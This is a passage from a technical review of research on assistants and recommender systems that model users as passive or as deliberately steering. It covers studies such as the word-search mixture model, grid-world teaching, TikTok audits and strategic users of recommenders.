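This shows that behaviour can reveal a cognitive limit quickly, but it doesn't test mismatch. The true rate was always one of the eleven values from 0 to 1 that the system considered, and the system had correct models of both the maze and how memories fade. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

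Their test of different noise levels is hard to interpret. Inference was slowest and least accurate at the highest setting of the parameter. The paper attributes this to more random behaviour, but in its own formula a higher setting makes behaviour less random. If the program followed this formula, the most consistent users were the hardest to learn about, much as the far-sighted driver in *Human irrationality* revealed the least about their preferences.

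### Users the system did not train with

A designer can also train a system on some types of user and test it on others. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, did this with an assistant that observes rewards during training but only the user's actions once it is in use. They proved that even the best fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than an assistant that knows the user's type. Their assistant therefore keeps estimating the type from the user's actions and acts on the latest estimate.

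They tested two versions. AdaptPool stores the best policy for each type in a training set and, at each step, uses the policy whose type is nearest to the current estimate. AdaptDQN trains a single neural network that takes the estimated type as an input, so it doesn't need to store a separate policy for each type.

The test is a fruit-gathering game on a five-by-five grid. A user's type is two numbers between −1 and 1, which give the user's values for two kinds of fruit. The assistant earns reward by collecting fruit the user likes, but loses 5 if it bumps into the user and 2 if it comes too close. The user ignores the assistant, so every user is passive in this report's sense, and the assistant is uncertain only about the user's preferences.

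AdaptDQN was trained on 81 user types, spaced 0.25 apart. AdaptDQN and AdaptPool were both tested on 441 types, spaced 0.1 apart, only 25 of which were also training types. Both methods did far better than three assistants that never adapted, in the worst case and on average. AdaptPool improved when it had more stored policies.

Two of the non-adaptive assistants were hedges. One minimised the largest regret over all user types, as in the block game, and the other maximised the average reward. Both stayed away from the user and all the fruit, which was safe with users who disliked the fruit but did not help users who liked it. Averaging over users without learning about them can produce an assistant that does almost nothing, which is a good reason to let a mixture's weights change with the user's behaviour.

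Ghosh and colleagues found that the assistant's estimate of the user's type was sometimes far from the truth, yet the assistant still did well. This usually happened when different types led to the same behaviour. For example, a user who slightly dislikes both fruits and a user who hates them will both stay away, so an assistant that confuses the two still predicts the user's movements correctly. Skalse and Abate's results concern the same kind of ambiguity. The ambiguity did little harm here because the assistant was helping with the same task in which it had observed the user. It could do more harm if the assistant used the inferred preferences in another task.

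The paper also gives a guarantee. If the type the assistant acts on is within a distance ε of the true one, the assistant loses at most

ε × c₁ × r / (1 − γ) + I × √(2 × c₂ × ε) × r / (1 − γ)²

Here r is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount rate, and I measures how strongly the user's actions affect what happens next. The constants c₁ and c₂ measure how quickly rewards and user behaviour change with the type. The loss shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, as it should, but the formula is far too loose for the game used in the experiments. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100r in total, yet the formula allows a loss of about 7,100r if I and both constants are 1 and ε is 0.25. The allowed loss falls below 100r only if the estimate is within about 0.00005 of the truth. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the game results rather than the guarantee.

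The assistant also had plenty of time to learn. It updated its estimate once per episode of 500 moves, and the experiment ran for 1,000 episodes, whereas the word-search mixture had only 30 answers. Most of the test types were new, but they all came from the same two-dimensional space as the training types. The experiment didn't test users outside that space, such as one who disliked a third fruit or one who chose their moves to guide the assistant.

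### Assistants that can only make suggestions

Some assistants only offer advice and leave every decision to the user. They must estimate how likely the user is to take the advice and what the user will do otherwise. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed such an assistant to infer the biases that lead people to reject good suggestions. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, measured what happens when the assistant wrongly estimates how willing the user is to take advice.

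In the first example, perfect advice makes things worse. A user can turn left for a sure reward of 0.5, or turn right and face another choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. Without advice, an inexperienced user takes the 0.5, and would choose at random if they reached the second junction.

Suppose the assistant always recommends the best plan and the user follows each suggestion with probability a. At the second junction the user then earns a on average, so the whole task is worth

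(1 − a) × 0.5 + a × a

This is more than 0.5 only if a is above 0.5. At a = 0.25 it is 0.44, because the user is sometimes persuaded to leave the safe route but then ignores the advice needed to make leaving worthwhile. An assistant with the correct value, a = 0.25, should recommend the safe route. Dieckow and Murena prove that advice chosen for the actual user in this way never leaves that user worse off than no advice.

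They then tested assistants in a grid world where simulated users head for a target but are drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. Across 20 randomly generated sets of these attractions, advice tailored to a known user earned more on average than advice that was optimal for the task, and the results varied less. The advantage was greatest when users rarely accepted suggestions.

Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated the acceptance rate. Their two-junction example shows that this depends on the task. The figures below come from the formula above, first with a loss of 1 for the wrong turn and then with a loss of 10.

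| Loss from the wrong turn | Acceptance rate above which the best plan is worth recommending | Largest loss from overestimating the rate | Largest loss from underestimating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50 per cent | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| **10** | 91 per cent | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Underestimating the user is the worse error when the penalty is mild, because the assistant takes the safe route with someone who could have earned the full reward. Overestimating the user is worse when the penalty is severe, so a designer should be most careful about assuming compliance where half-followed advice is dangerous, such as a change of medication that requires a follow-up test.

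An assistant that doesn't know the user can maintain a belief about the acceptance rate and the user's own habits. After each action, Dieckow and Murena's assistant updates this belief with

P(action) = a × [1 if it was the suggested action, otherwise 0] + (1 − a) × P(action if the user ignores the advice)

This has the same form as the mixture of passive and active models, with the acceptance rate as the mixing weight. The assistant then draws several possible users from its belief, finds the best advice policy for each, averages those policies, and picks a suggestion at random from the average.

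The system can learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance. Suppose the user defers to suggestions at a rate of either 0.2 or 0.8, and otherwise takes the suggested action half the time anyway. The probability of following a suggestion is then 0.6 at the lower rate and 0.9 at the higher, so an acceptance favours the higher rate by only 1.5 to 1. The probability of refusing is 0.4 at the lower rate and 0.1 at the higher, so a refusal favours the lower rate by 4 to 1.

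In a grid world with strongly repellent zones, this assistant did as well as one that knew the user's true parameters, for acceptance rates up to 0.3, and clearly better than one that always gave task-optimal advice. Dieckow and Murena also paired it with a user who moved at random, whom none of its models fitted well, and it did about as well as the assistant that gave task-optimal advice. Unlike most of the tests above, this one involved a user from outside the system's model family, and the wrong model did no visible harm. That is encouraging, but a random user is a mild test because they have no pattern for the assistant to misread. A user with consistent habits that the model lacks could mislead it more.

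In a further test, the user became less willing to listen over time, and the assistant could choose to say nothing. It learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

A user may also reject good advice because it is too much work to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the example of a sweeping rewrite of a computer program, which may be better than a small patch but much harder to inspect. In their user model, the probability of acceptance rises with the value of a proposal and falls with its distance from what the user has now:

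P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × g(distance))))

The parameter κ sets how decisively the user responds, ρ sets how much large changes put the user off, and g turns distance into effort. An assistant without the effort term would take every refusal as a sign that the user dislikes the result.

The most useful proposal for learning ρ is one that the user will probably refuse. In the paper's illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals the distance, and effort grows with the square of the distance. The user is most likely to accept a proposal at distance 1, with a probability of 62 per cent. The probability falls to 50 per cent at distance 2 and 18 per cent at distance 3. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much can be learned about a parameter from an answer, is three times as high at distance 3 as at distance 2 and about 50 times as high as at distance 1.

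In simulation, a planner that accounted for both the effort and the value of learning did better than planners that ignored the effort or planned only for the next response, provided that the difficulty of checking proposals held the user back.

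## Experiments with people

Every simulated user in the word search exactly followed one of the two models in the mixture, which no real person does. Peltola and colleagues also ran the search with people, and the mixture again beat the passive model. Milli and Dragan analysed data from people paid to teach and found that the passive model did slightly better. Later experiments on other tasks help explain the difference.

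### The word search with ten participants

Ten university students and researchers took part. Each searched for 20 target words with a passive-model system and for the same 20 with a mixture-model system, in random order. The participant saw the target, and the system then asked 15 questions, each about whether a particular word was relevant to the target. For each target, both systems asked the same first question. They also looked the same and paused equally long between questions, and participants didn't know which one they were using. Anyone who helped a system find the target quickly enough won an extra cinema ticket.

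A question about the target earned a reward of 1, and a question about any other word earned noticeably less. The mixture earned more reward on average, and the difference was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). With ten people, a two-sided paired t-test gives p < 0.01 only if the average advantage is larger than the standard deviation of the individual advantages, so the benefit must have been fairly consistent. But the task was small enough that a program picking among the 20 words at random, with repeats, would ask about the target at least once in 54 per cent of searches.

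Before the searches, participants had rated how relevant every word was to every other on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers used these ratings to generate answers, the reward was lower than people had achieved live with the passive-model system. They concluded that people change their answers during the interaction. That is plausible, but some of the drop could also come from converting the ratings to yes or no answers, or from the fact that filling in a table of 400 ratings is a different task from answering one question at a time.

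The study didn't test a system that used the active model alone, so its results can't separate the benefit of hedging from the benefit of expecting users to steer the system. In an early version of the paper, the researchers also doubted whether the mixture model had performed better because participants had a useful mental picture of the system, since they had not controlled for other human factors.

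The mixture may also have coped better with disagreements about meaning. The rewards came from word vectors, so a participant might see a connection between two words that the vectors don't capture. A system with a passive model would treat that person's yes as strong evidence for the wrong targets. The mixture can attribute the yes to steering and so give it less weight. A passive model with extra noise might have achieved the same, but nobody tested one.

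### People with a reason to teach

Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online walked through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or cost 2 points per tile, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. One group earned money only for their own walks. The other group learned that another person would watch their walk and then cross a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points.

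The second group did behave more like teachers. They were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which showed that these tiles carried no penalty.

Milli and Dragan gave the recorded walks to a passive-model system and an active-model system. Each started with equal odds on all eight reward functions and had to name the right one. The pairings came out in this order, from most to least accurate:

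| Place | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Paid to teach | Passive model |
| **2** | Paid to teach | Active model |
| **3** | Paid only for their own walk | Passive model |
| **4** | Paid only for their own walk | Active model |

In theory, the active model with teachers should rank first and the passive model with teachers second, but the order was reversed in the experiment. This difference was not significant, so the data show only that the active model lacked its expected advantage, not that the passive model is better with teachers. The two mismatches ranked first and fourth, and the difference between them was significant and in the predicted direction.

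### How much variation between people explains

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had simply walked to the goal, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The passive model fitted better for 89.7 per cent of the people paid only for their own walks, while the active model fitted better for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. If the groups were equal in size, that 70.0 per cent is 21 people out of 30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 83 per cent.

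In a simulated group where 70 per cent of people taught and the rest only did the task, the active-model system's accuracy fell from 100 to 90 per cent, while the passive-model system's hardly changed. These figures imply that the active-model system was right about only two thirds of the non-teachers, since 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.90.

As in the grass example, this happens because someone who is only heading for the goal may happen not to step on a safe colour, and an active-model system takes this as a sign of danger. A passive-model system can still learn from a real teacher because, under either model, walking over a colour is evidence that it is safe.

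A second simulation let each person mix the two strategies step by step. The single mixing weight α that best fitted the whole teaching group was 0.5. If everyone had that value, the active-model system would be right 97 per cent of the time. But the values that best fitted each individual tended towards one end of the range or the other, and with those the accuracy fell back to 90 per cent. It fell because people who never teach give the system no signals, whereas teaching in half of the steps usually gives it enough over a whole walk.

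The half-and-half mixture also predicted the teachers' walks far better than either pure model did. This is weaker evidence of how much people taught than it seems, because a mixture with only 1 per cent of one model also did far better than either pure model. Suppose a step has a probability of one in a million under the active model and one half under the passive model. Adding the passive model with a weight of 1 per cent raises the probability to about 0.005, which is 5,000 times as high. A few such steps could account for most of the improvement.

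When the system used the half-and-half mixture as its user model, it inferred the teachers' reward functions no better than before. Milli and Dragan's counterexample about prediction and inference shows one way this can happen, but doesn't establish that it happened that way here.

Variation between people therefore explains only part of the result. In simulation, an active-model system with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the passive-model system. With the real walks it didn't, so people must have also departed from the active model in some other way that reduced the system's performance more. Milli and Dragan call these departures "unknown unknowns" and regard them as the main reason to prefer the passive model. The active model they used was a reasonable one to test, since it came from cognitive science and its settings were chosen to match these same demonstrations.

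### People who steer an optimiser

*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether steering helps when the system treats every answer as accurate. Twenty-one participants worked with a program to find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. The program chose a horizontal position and asked how high the curve was there. Participants could answer with any height they liked.

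The program estimated the whole curve from the answers, along with its uncertainty at each position. It then asked about the position where the estimate plus the uncertainty was highest. Participants could exploit this rule. If the program had found a minor peak and the highest one was further left, they could make it explore there by exaggerating a height on the left.

The score was the highest true value found so far, scaled from 0 to 100. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same program on the same curves with true answers. People scored higher than the baseline (p < 0.001) and improved faster (p = 0.031). Only two of the 21 participants did worse. One had not understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what the program would do.

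Answers were 19.7 away from the truth on average, on a scale where 100 was the most the screen allowed. Moderate steering was associated with the best scores. Participants who knew this type of optimiser did no better overall, though they seemed to need fewer steps.

These results support the middle inequality of the ranking, which says that an active user does at least as well as a passive one with a passive-model system. The conditions were favourable because participants could see the solution, had practice rounds and watched the program's estimate change after every answer. In a small pilot that did not display the program's estimate or past answers, people were much less able to steer.

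Steering also has a drawback that the score did not measure. Exaggerated answers leave the program with an inaccurate estimate of the curve. This doesn't matter once the program has found the top, but it could matter a great deal in a recommender that stores a user's answers and relies on them later. Colella and colleagues did not test a program designed to correct for exaggeration.

### Active-model systems with human teachers

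*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports the comparison missing from the word search. Twenty university students each taught five maps of good, bad and neutral tiles to a passive-model learner and an active-model learner, in random order. At each step, the student picked one of ten arrows shown on randomly chosen tiles, which told the learner to move that way from that tile. Students could see the learner's current estimates and the moves it would make.

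The passive-model learner adjusted its estimates to make the chosen move look better. The active-model learner did this too, and also favoured estimates under which the chosen arrow would have taught it more than the other nine. It therefore learned something from the arrows the student did not choose.

The active-model learner ended closer to the true map, chose moves more like the correct ones and collected more reward (p < 0.01 for each). When a program picked the arrows at random, the advantage disappeared and the results varied much more. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to over-interpretation, meaning that the learner treated random choices as if they carried a message. A random program is not the same as a passive person, but the theory predicts this mistake when a learner with an active model is paired with a passive user.

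Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested a hedge on single messages. Each of 99 participants played a guide advising 28 tourists on which mushrooms to pick. A mushroom's colour and pattern determined its value. The guide sent each tourist one message, which either told them to pick a particular mushroom or described what one feature was worth. Some tourists would visit only the patch that the guide could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches.

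A literal system took each message at face value. Four active-model systems assumed the guide had chosen the message that would earn the tourist the most over a certain number of patches. The first was given the true number, the second assumed one patch, the third assumed four, and the fourth inferred the number together with the mushroom values. This last system was a mixture over different kinds of active user. It could infer a lot about the guide from the form of the message, because guides tended to give instructions for a single patch and descriptions for several.

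The researchers measured the average reward each system would earn on unknown patches. They also let the systems keep learning from their own choices, and measured how much reward each system lost over 25 choices compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

| System | Average reward on unknown patches | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| **No message** | n/a | 12.14 |
| **Literal** | 0.79 | 10.23 |
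| **Active, fixed number of patches (two versions)** | 0.83 and 0.91 | 9.76 and 9.67 |
| **Active, number of patches inferred** | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| **Active, number of patches known** | 0.93 | 9.42 |

The hedge did slightly better than the system that knew the true number on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. Even the systems with a fixed assumption, which was wrong for about two thirds of the tourists, beat the literal one. The comparison favours the active models somewhat, because Sumers and colleagues picked the optimality parameter that worked best for two of them on these same messages. Every guide was trying to help, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with passive users.

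Guides did not follow the active model exactly. It predicted that they would exaggerate a feature's value when this earned the tourist more, but they regularly chose a true description instead. People who were happy to give a program false heights on a curve may be less willing to tell another person something false.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined feedback in free-form chat. A learner with extra assumptions about how people give feedback performed nearly as well as human learners, and better than one that used only the explicit sentiment. When one person taught another, the teacher mostly described what was valuable at first, then moved to praise and criticism as the learner improved. A model of how someone teaches can therefore go out of date within a session.

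### Why the two studies differ

The passive model's lead in the grid world could be chance, but that would still leave unexplained why a mixture clearly helped in one study and did nothing in the other. The missing active-only condition can't be the reason, because both studies compared a mixture with the passive model. Several other differences between the studies might explain the result.

| Difference | Word search | Grid world | Tested with people? |
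|---|---|---|---|
| **Interaction** | A new question after every answer | A whole walk with no response from the learner | Not directly |
| **Mixing weight** | Learned from the participant's answers | The same for everyone | Partly, in the mushroom task |
| **Measure** | Reward collected | Naming the right reward function | Partly, in the arrow and mushroom tasks |
| **Sample** | 10 people, 400 searches | 60 people in two groups | No, because nobody reran either task |
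| **Who was learning** | A program | Another person, as far as participants knew | No |

Repeated interaction gives people a chance to notice and correct the system's misunderstandings. The pilot by Colella and colleagues is weak evidence that people steer better when they can see the system respond. But an active model also helped with single messages about mushrooms, where guides never learned what the tourists did, so it can work without repeated interaction. Whether repeated interaction would have made it work in the grid world is conjecture.

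A weight learned for each user is a more promising explanation. Milli and Dragan introduce their mixture test as one in which the robot estimates how far each person teaches, but in their reported results the system gives everyone the same weight. Their simulations suggest that this matters, since accuracy was 97 per cent when everyone had the average weight and 90 per cent when people differed. In the mushroom task, inferring the kind of guide from each message beat both fixed assumptions. Nobody has tried individual weights on the grid-world walks.

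The choice of measure probably matters less. The active-model learner in the arrow task did best on both accuracy and reward. Switching between accuracy and reward did reverse the order of the two best systems in the mushroom task, but they were almost level. The grid-world measure also counts only the most probable reward function, so a system gets no credit for being more confident when it is right.

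Sample size could account for some of the gap. A study of ten people can detect only a large effect, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the effect's size. The grid-world study had about 30 people in the teaching group, which is too few to tell a small loss from a small gain.

The active model may also have described people less accurately in the grid world. In the experiments where expecting active users helped, people chose from a short list of options: yes or no, ten arrows, or 25 messages. In the grid world they made up a route, and the model had to predict which route a teacher would choose. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million ten-step routes. This explanation would fit Milli and Dragan's finding that people departed from the model in unidentified ways, but it is conjecture, because the tasks differed in other respects too.

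Some findings from the grid-world walks, now about a decade old, and the 2019 word search have reappeared in later studies. People's tendency to steer reappeared in the curve task, and the benefit of expecting helpful people to choose their responses deliberately reappeared in the arrow and mushroom tasks. The arrow task also showed again the danger of assuming deliberate choices when there are none, though it used a program instead of a human teacher. The passive model's good performance with people who were trying to teach has not reappeared, and the two closest later studies suggest the opposite. All of these later studies tested the same ideas on new tasks, which is weaker evidence than an exact replication.

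### Estimating whether a user will accept help

A robot can also keep a separate belief about each user's willingness to comply. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested this in a game where a person steers a robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery squares. The person could judge these squares with 90 per cent accuracy in clear areas and 40 per cent in fog, while the robot was 75 per cent accurate everywhere, so neither should always defer to the other. The robot could allow the person's move, block it or replace it with its own, and the person could accept the robot's decision or insist on their own.

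In a first experiment, with data from 29 people, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to step in. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants liked that style least. They preferred a robot that blocked their move and explained why. A system that learns only which style scores highest would not detect this preference.

The adaptive robot started very uncertain about how likely the user was to comply. It updated its belief after each of the user's reactions, then simulated how this user might respond before deciding whether and how to step in. The researchers recruited 28 new people and analysed data from 25. Teams scored higher with the adaptive robot than with one following the fixed rule (p < 0.001). Participants also trusted it more, and 68 per cent preferred it to the alternatives.

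This doesn't show that the belief about compliance caused the improvement. The fixed-rule robot also planned only a short way ahead, so better planning alone might explain the improvement. Natarajan and colleagues compared the same kind of planner with and without a user model, but only in simulation. The user model helped the simulated users, especially unskilled ones. The human participants played two rounds with each robot, too few to show whether its estimate of compliance stays accurate as people come to trust it more or less.

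### Helping people to teach

Milli and Dragan suggested making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teachers. The learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* combines the two approaches by using a model of the teacher to decide what to tell the teacher. Thirty people taught it rules for sorting cards into two bins, such as putting red cards in one and blue cards in the other. A teacher with this rule in mind may keep placing red and blue cards but forget to show that shape doesn't matter.

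The learner kept several candidate models of the teacher, each assuming a different strength of these biases. It gave more weight to the models that had predicted the teacher's actions. When it detected that the teacher probably overestimated what the learner knew, it named the conclusion the teacher seemed to want and an alternative it had not yet ruled out.

The researchers compared the full model with two learners that had no model of the teacher's beliefs. These learners could also make two statements at once, either when the full model would have done so or at random, so that any advantage of the full model wouldn't come simply from saying more. People chose more informative cards with the full model and rated its feedback more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others.

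The gain in efficiency was small. Teachers tended to need fewer cards to end a session successfully, but the overall difference was only marginally significant, and sessions took no less time. Many participants said that they couldn't tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach. The task was simple enough for people to find an adequate strategy with any of the three learners, so a harder task would better test whether more informative teaching also saves effort.

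## Evidence from recommender systems that users steer

Recommenders are probably the most common systems that model their users as passive. A video or music feed usually treats clicks, likes and viewing time as signs of taste, and assumes that a user would react to an item the same way whichever algorithm picked it. That assumption is wrong if users steer their feeds. According to theory, this is the milder mismatch, but it can still do harm when the platform changes its algorithm or uses the data for another purpose.

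### An experiment with a music player

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player with like, dislike and skip buttons, and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so people's behaviour could not change what they heard during the sessions.

The researchers varied what participants believed. They told half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

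People who thought likes mattered more gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than the uninformed group, and people who thought listening time mattered more gave 3.0 fewer (p < 0.001 for both). The two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4. The first average is about 80 per cent higher than the second, although the ratio given in the paper's abstract is 1.9.

Expecting personal recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for roughly 18 per cent less time. People who skip faster hear more songs they could like, but the conclusion was the same for likes per song. People seem to have given up some listening to tell the algorithm more about their taste, as an active user would.

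The two effects did not reinforce each other, which surprised the researchers. If people were using likes to improve their own recommendations, hearing that likes mattered should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations. Some participants may just have been following what sounded like an instruction. However, people told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes. The researchers also cite changes in how much listening times varied, but these were not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The effect of expecting recommendations is therefore better evidence of steering, because those instructions didn't tell anyone which buttons to use.

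### What users say they do

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent of participants as clearly steering, 28 per cent as not steering and 25 per cent as unclear. The 47 per cent figure is rough, because its standard deviation was 19 percentage points and the question gave examples of steering.

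Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 TikTok users and found that nearly 60 per cent acted to influence their future feeds. Some deliberately watched what they wanted more of, while others used likes and follows. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users and came from a paid online panel, so the percentage may not hold for users in general.

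Active users don't all want the same thing. Some participants in the music study gave a "like" to songs they disliked to hear similar artists. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, used private browsing, or tried to be unpredictable so that the algorithm wouldn't pigeonhole them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers users who act together to amplify content. A system that assumes every deliberate response is meant to teach it the user's own taste would misread many of these people.

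*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports from interviews that people also steer through signals that platforms treat as involuntary, for example by adjusting how long they stay on a video. Users can therefore still steer a platform that ignores likes and measures viewing time.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposing view that users mostly don't behave strategically, and that those who do are generally cooperative. The experiment shows that people will steer when someone tells them how an algorithm works, but it doesn't measure how often they steer in ordinary use. The surveys suggest that many people do so at least sometimes.

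### What live platforms can show

An audit can show whether steering works. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a TikTok account to watch cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to new accounts to test different behaviour from the same starting point. Each account then saw 200 videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of its feed |
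|---|---|
| **Kept watching them** | 30.5 per cent |
| **Skipped them** | 16 per cent |
| **Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested"** | 4.75 per cent |

The last figure did not differ significantly from the share on accounts with no such history. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five.

The researchers then had some accounts stop skipping and watch the videos again. In 11 of 15 runs, these accounts received significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but watching cooking videos to the end is new evidence of interest, so the algorithm may have been right to show more of them. Because programs operated all the accounts, the audit shows how skipping changes a feed but not why a person would skip.

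In records from real users, by contrast, a skip looks the same whether the user is bored or trying to steer the recommendations. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used viewing histories donated by TikTok users and found that their interactions correlated more with videos they had recently seen than with upcoming recommendations. People may therefore overestimate how much a single like changes what comes next. This is compatible with the audit's results, because its accounts sent the same signal consistently over 200 videos.

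In a field experiment, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and overall use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues propose that users' responses revealed a taste for celebrity videos, which the recommender then served more often. These users weren't necessarily steering, but the result suggests that a week of unusual behaviour can affect a feed for much longer.

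### When steering helps the platform too

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model a platform that first commits to an algorithm and a set of user models. An active user knows both and maximises long-run payoff minus a penalty for departing from the choice with the highest immediate payoff. The platform learns about the user by Bayes' rule.

In the paper's main example, the platform has three user models: someone who clicks only on horror films, only on comedies, or on both. Suppose, to use illustrative figures, that a user likes 80 per cent of the horror films and 10 per cent of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only model, so the platform treats her as liking both and shows her equal numbers of each. She then clicks on 45 of every 100 films shown. If she ignores the few comedies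 she likes, the platform shows her almost entirely horror and she clicks on about 80 of every 100.

The platform also gains, because it earns money from clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that, under a fixed algorithm, steering never lowers the platform's payoff if the user and platform have the same payoff. They prove the same for some cases where the user's and platform's interests only partly agree, including this one. Even so, the platform has learned something false, that she never enjoys a comedy.

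### How the data mislead after a change

Suppose another user's feed contains only cooking and travel videos, and the platform gives each topic a share proportional to the percentage of its videos she watches. She likes 80 per cent of the cooking videos and 40 per cent of the travel videos, but she wants an even mix. If she watched everything she liked, cooking would fill two thirds of her feed. She therefore skips half the cooking videos she likes, so that she watches 40 per cent of each topic and the platform shows her equal amounts of both. In every 100 videos it then shows her, she skips 20 cooking videos she would have enjoyed.

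The platform's user model now predicts her behaviour perfectly. It predicts that she will watch 40 per cent of the cooking videos, and she does. The model's error appears only when the platform tries something new.

| What the platform wants to predict | Prediction from its records | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Views per 100 videos if both topics always get equal shares** | 40 | 60 |
| **Share of cooking videos she would watch on a separate recipe app** | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |

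If equal shares were guaranteed, she would have no reason to skip and would watch 40 cooking videos and 20 travel videos. But the platform already gets 40 views per 100 from her, so based on its records, the change would seem to gain nothing. It may keep the old algorithm, and she would have to keep skipping videos she likes. The recipe app may infer that she isn't very interested in cooking.

Collecting more data under the same algorithm doesn't help, because a passive user who actually likes 40 per cent of the cooking videos would leave the same record as a user who is steering her recommendations. Viewing rates alone can't distinguish the two, even with a mixture of passive and active user models. To find out which kind of user she is, the platform would have to guarantee her an even mix of videos, tell her so, and see whether she watches more cooking.

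Cen and colleagues prove that the platform's forecast can be about as wrong as possible. For any algorithm that gives every item some chance of being shown, there is an almost identical algorithm, and a user with some set of preferences, for which this happens. The proof assumes that the platform's payoff is about equally variable whatever the platform believes and however the user behaves. A tiny change to the algorithm can make a completely different way of steering work best for the user, so the user's behaviour changes abruptly. The error can be this large even if the platform's user models can represent almost any behaviour. With passive users, by contrast, the forecast error shrinks as the models become more detailed.

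Adding user models can also make things worse. In the horror example, the user benefits because the platform mistakes her selective clicking for a dislike of all comedies. If the platform adds a model that fits her clicks better but gives her a worse feed, she would lose that benefit. She might then have to steer harder, and the platform could earn less.

These theorems show that bad cases exist but don't show that they are common, and none of the studies of real users measured how much steering reduces the accuracy of a platform's forecasts. But the ranking of the mismatches doesn't rule out such errors, because it compares payoffs on the current task and leaves out the effects of reusing the data.

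### When steering hurts other users

Haupt and colleagues show that steering can do harm even if the platform never changes its algorithm. In their model, a new user sees a trial feed, and the platform bases its later recommendations on what they watched. The user maximises enjoyment of the trial plus the value of the later recommendations. The platform has the same objective but assumes the viewing record reflects the user's true preferences.

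In the paper's example, a majority and a minority both like mainstream videos, and each group also has its own favourite kind. The table below applies the paper's rules to minority users who like 90 per cent of mainstream videos and 90 per cent of their own kind. Each of the three kinds fills a third of the trial, and later recommendations count twice as much as the trial.

| What a minority user watches in the trial | Enjoyment of the trial | Chance of getting minority recommendations | Total payoff |
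|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything they like** | 0.60 | 81 per cent | 2.05 |
| **Only the minority videos they like** | 0.30 | 100 per cent | 2.10 |
| **All minority videos, liked or not** | 0.27 | 100 per cent | 2.07 |

Skipping mainstream videos helps a minority user because the platform might otherwise take them for a member of the majority. The paper gives the last row as the equilibrium, but the second row is better under the paper's own recommendation rule. A user who avoids mainstream videos always gets minority recommendations, so watching disliked videos brings no further benefit.

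The gain from steering is small, and recommending mainstream videos to everyone would give these users 2.40. Steering also makes things harder for other members of the group, because the platform learns that minority users never watch mainstream videos and is then more likely to misclassify one who does.

### Giving users less reason to steer

Haupt and colleagues prove that a platform which correctly anticipated steering would serve users at least as well as one that takes their behaviour at face value. However, the first platform would need to know the true distribution of users' tastes, and most of the data it could learn this from already reflects steering.

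They suggest three changes that need less knowledge:

- **Give minorities more weight when choosing recommendations.** Minority users then have less need to exaggerate, but the platform may misclassify more of the majority.
- **Promise to ignore views of mainstream videos.** Users can then watch them freely, although the platform has less evidence to work with. In the TikTok survey, about 30 per cent of respondents said they would watch a wider range of videos in a private mode.
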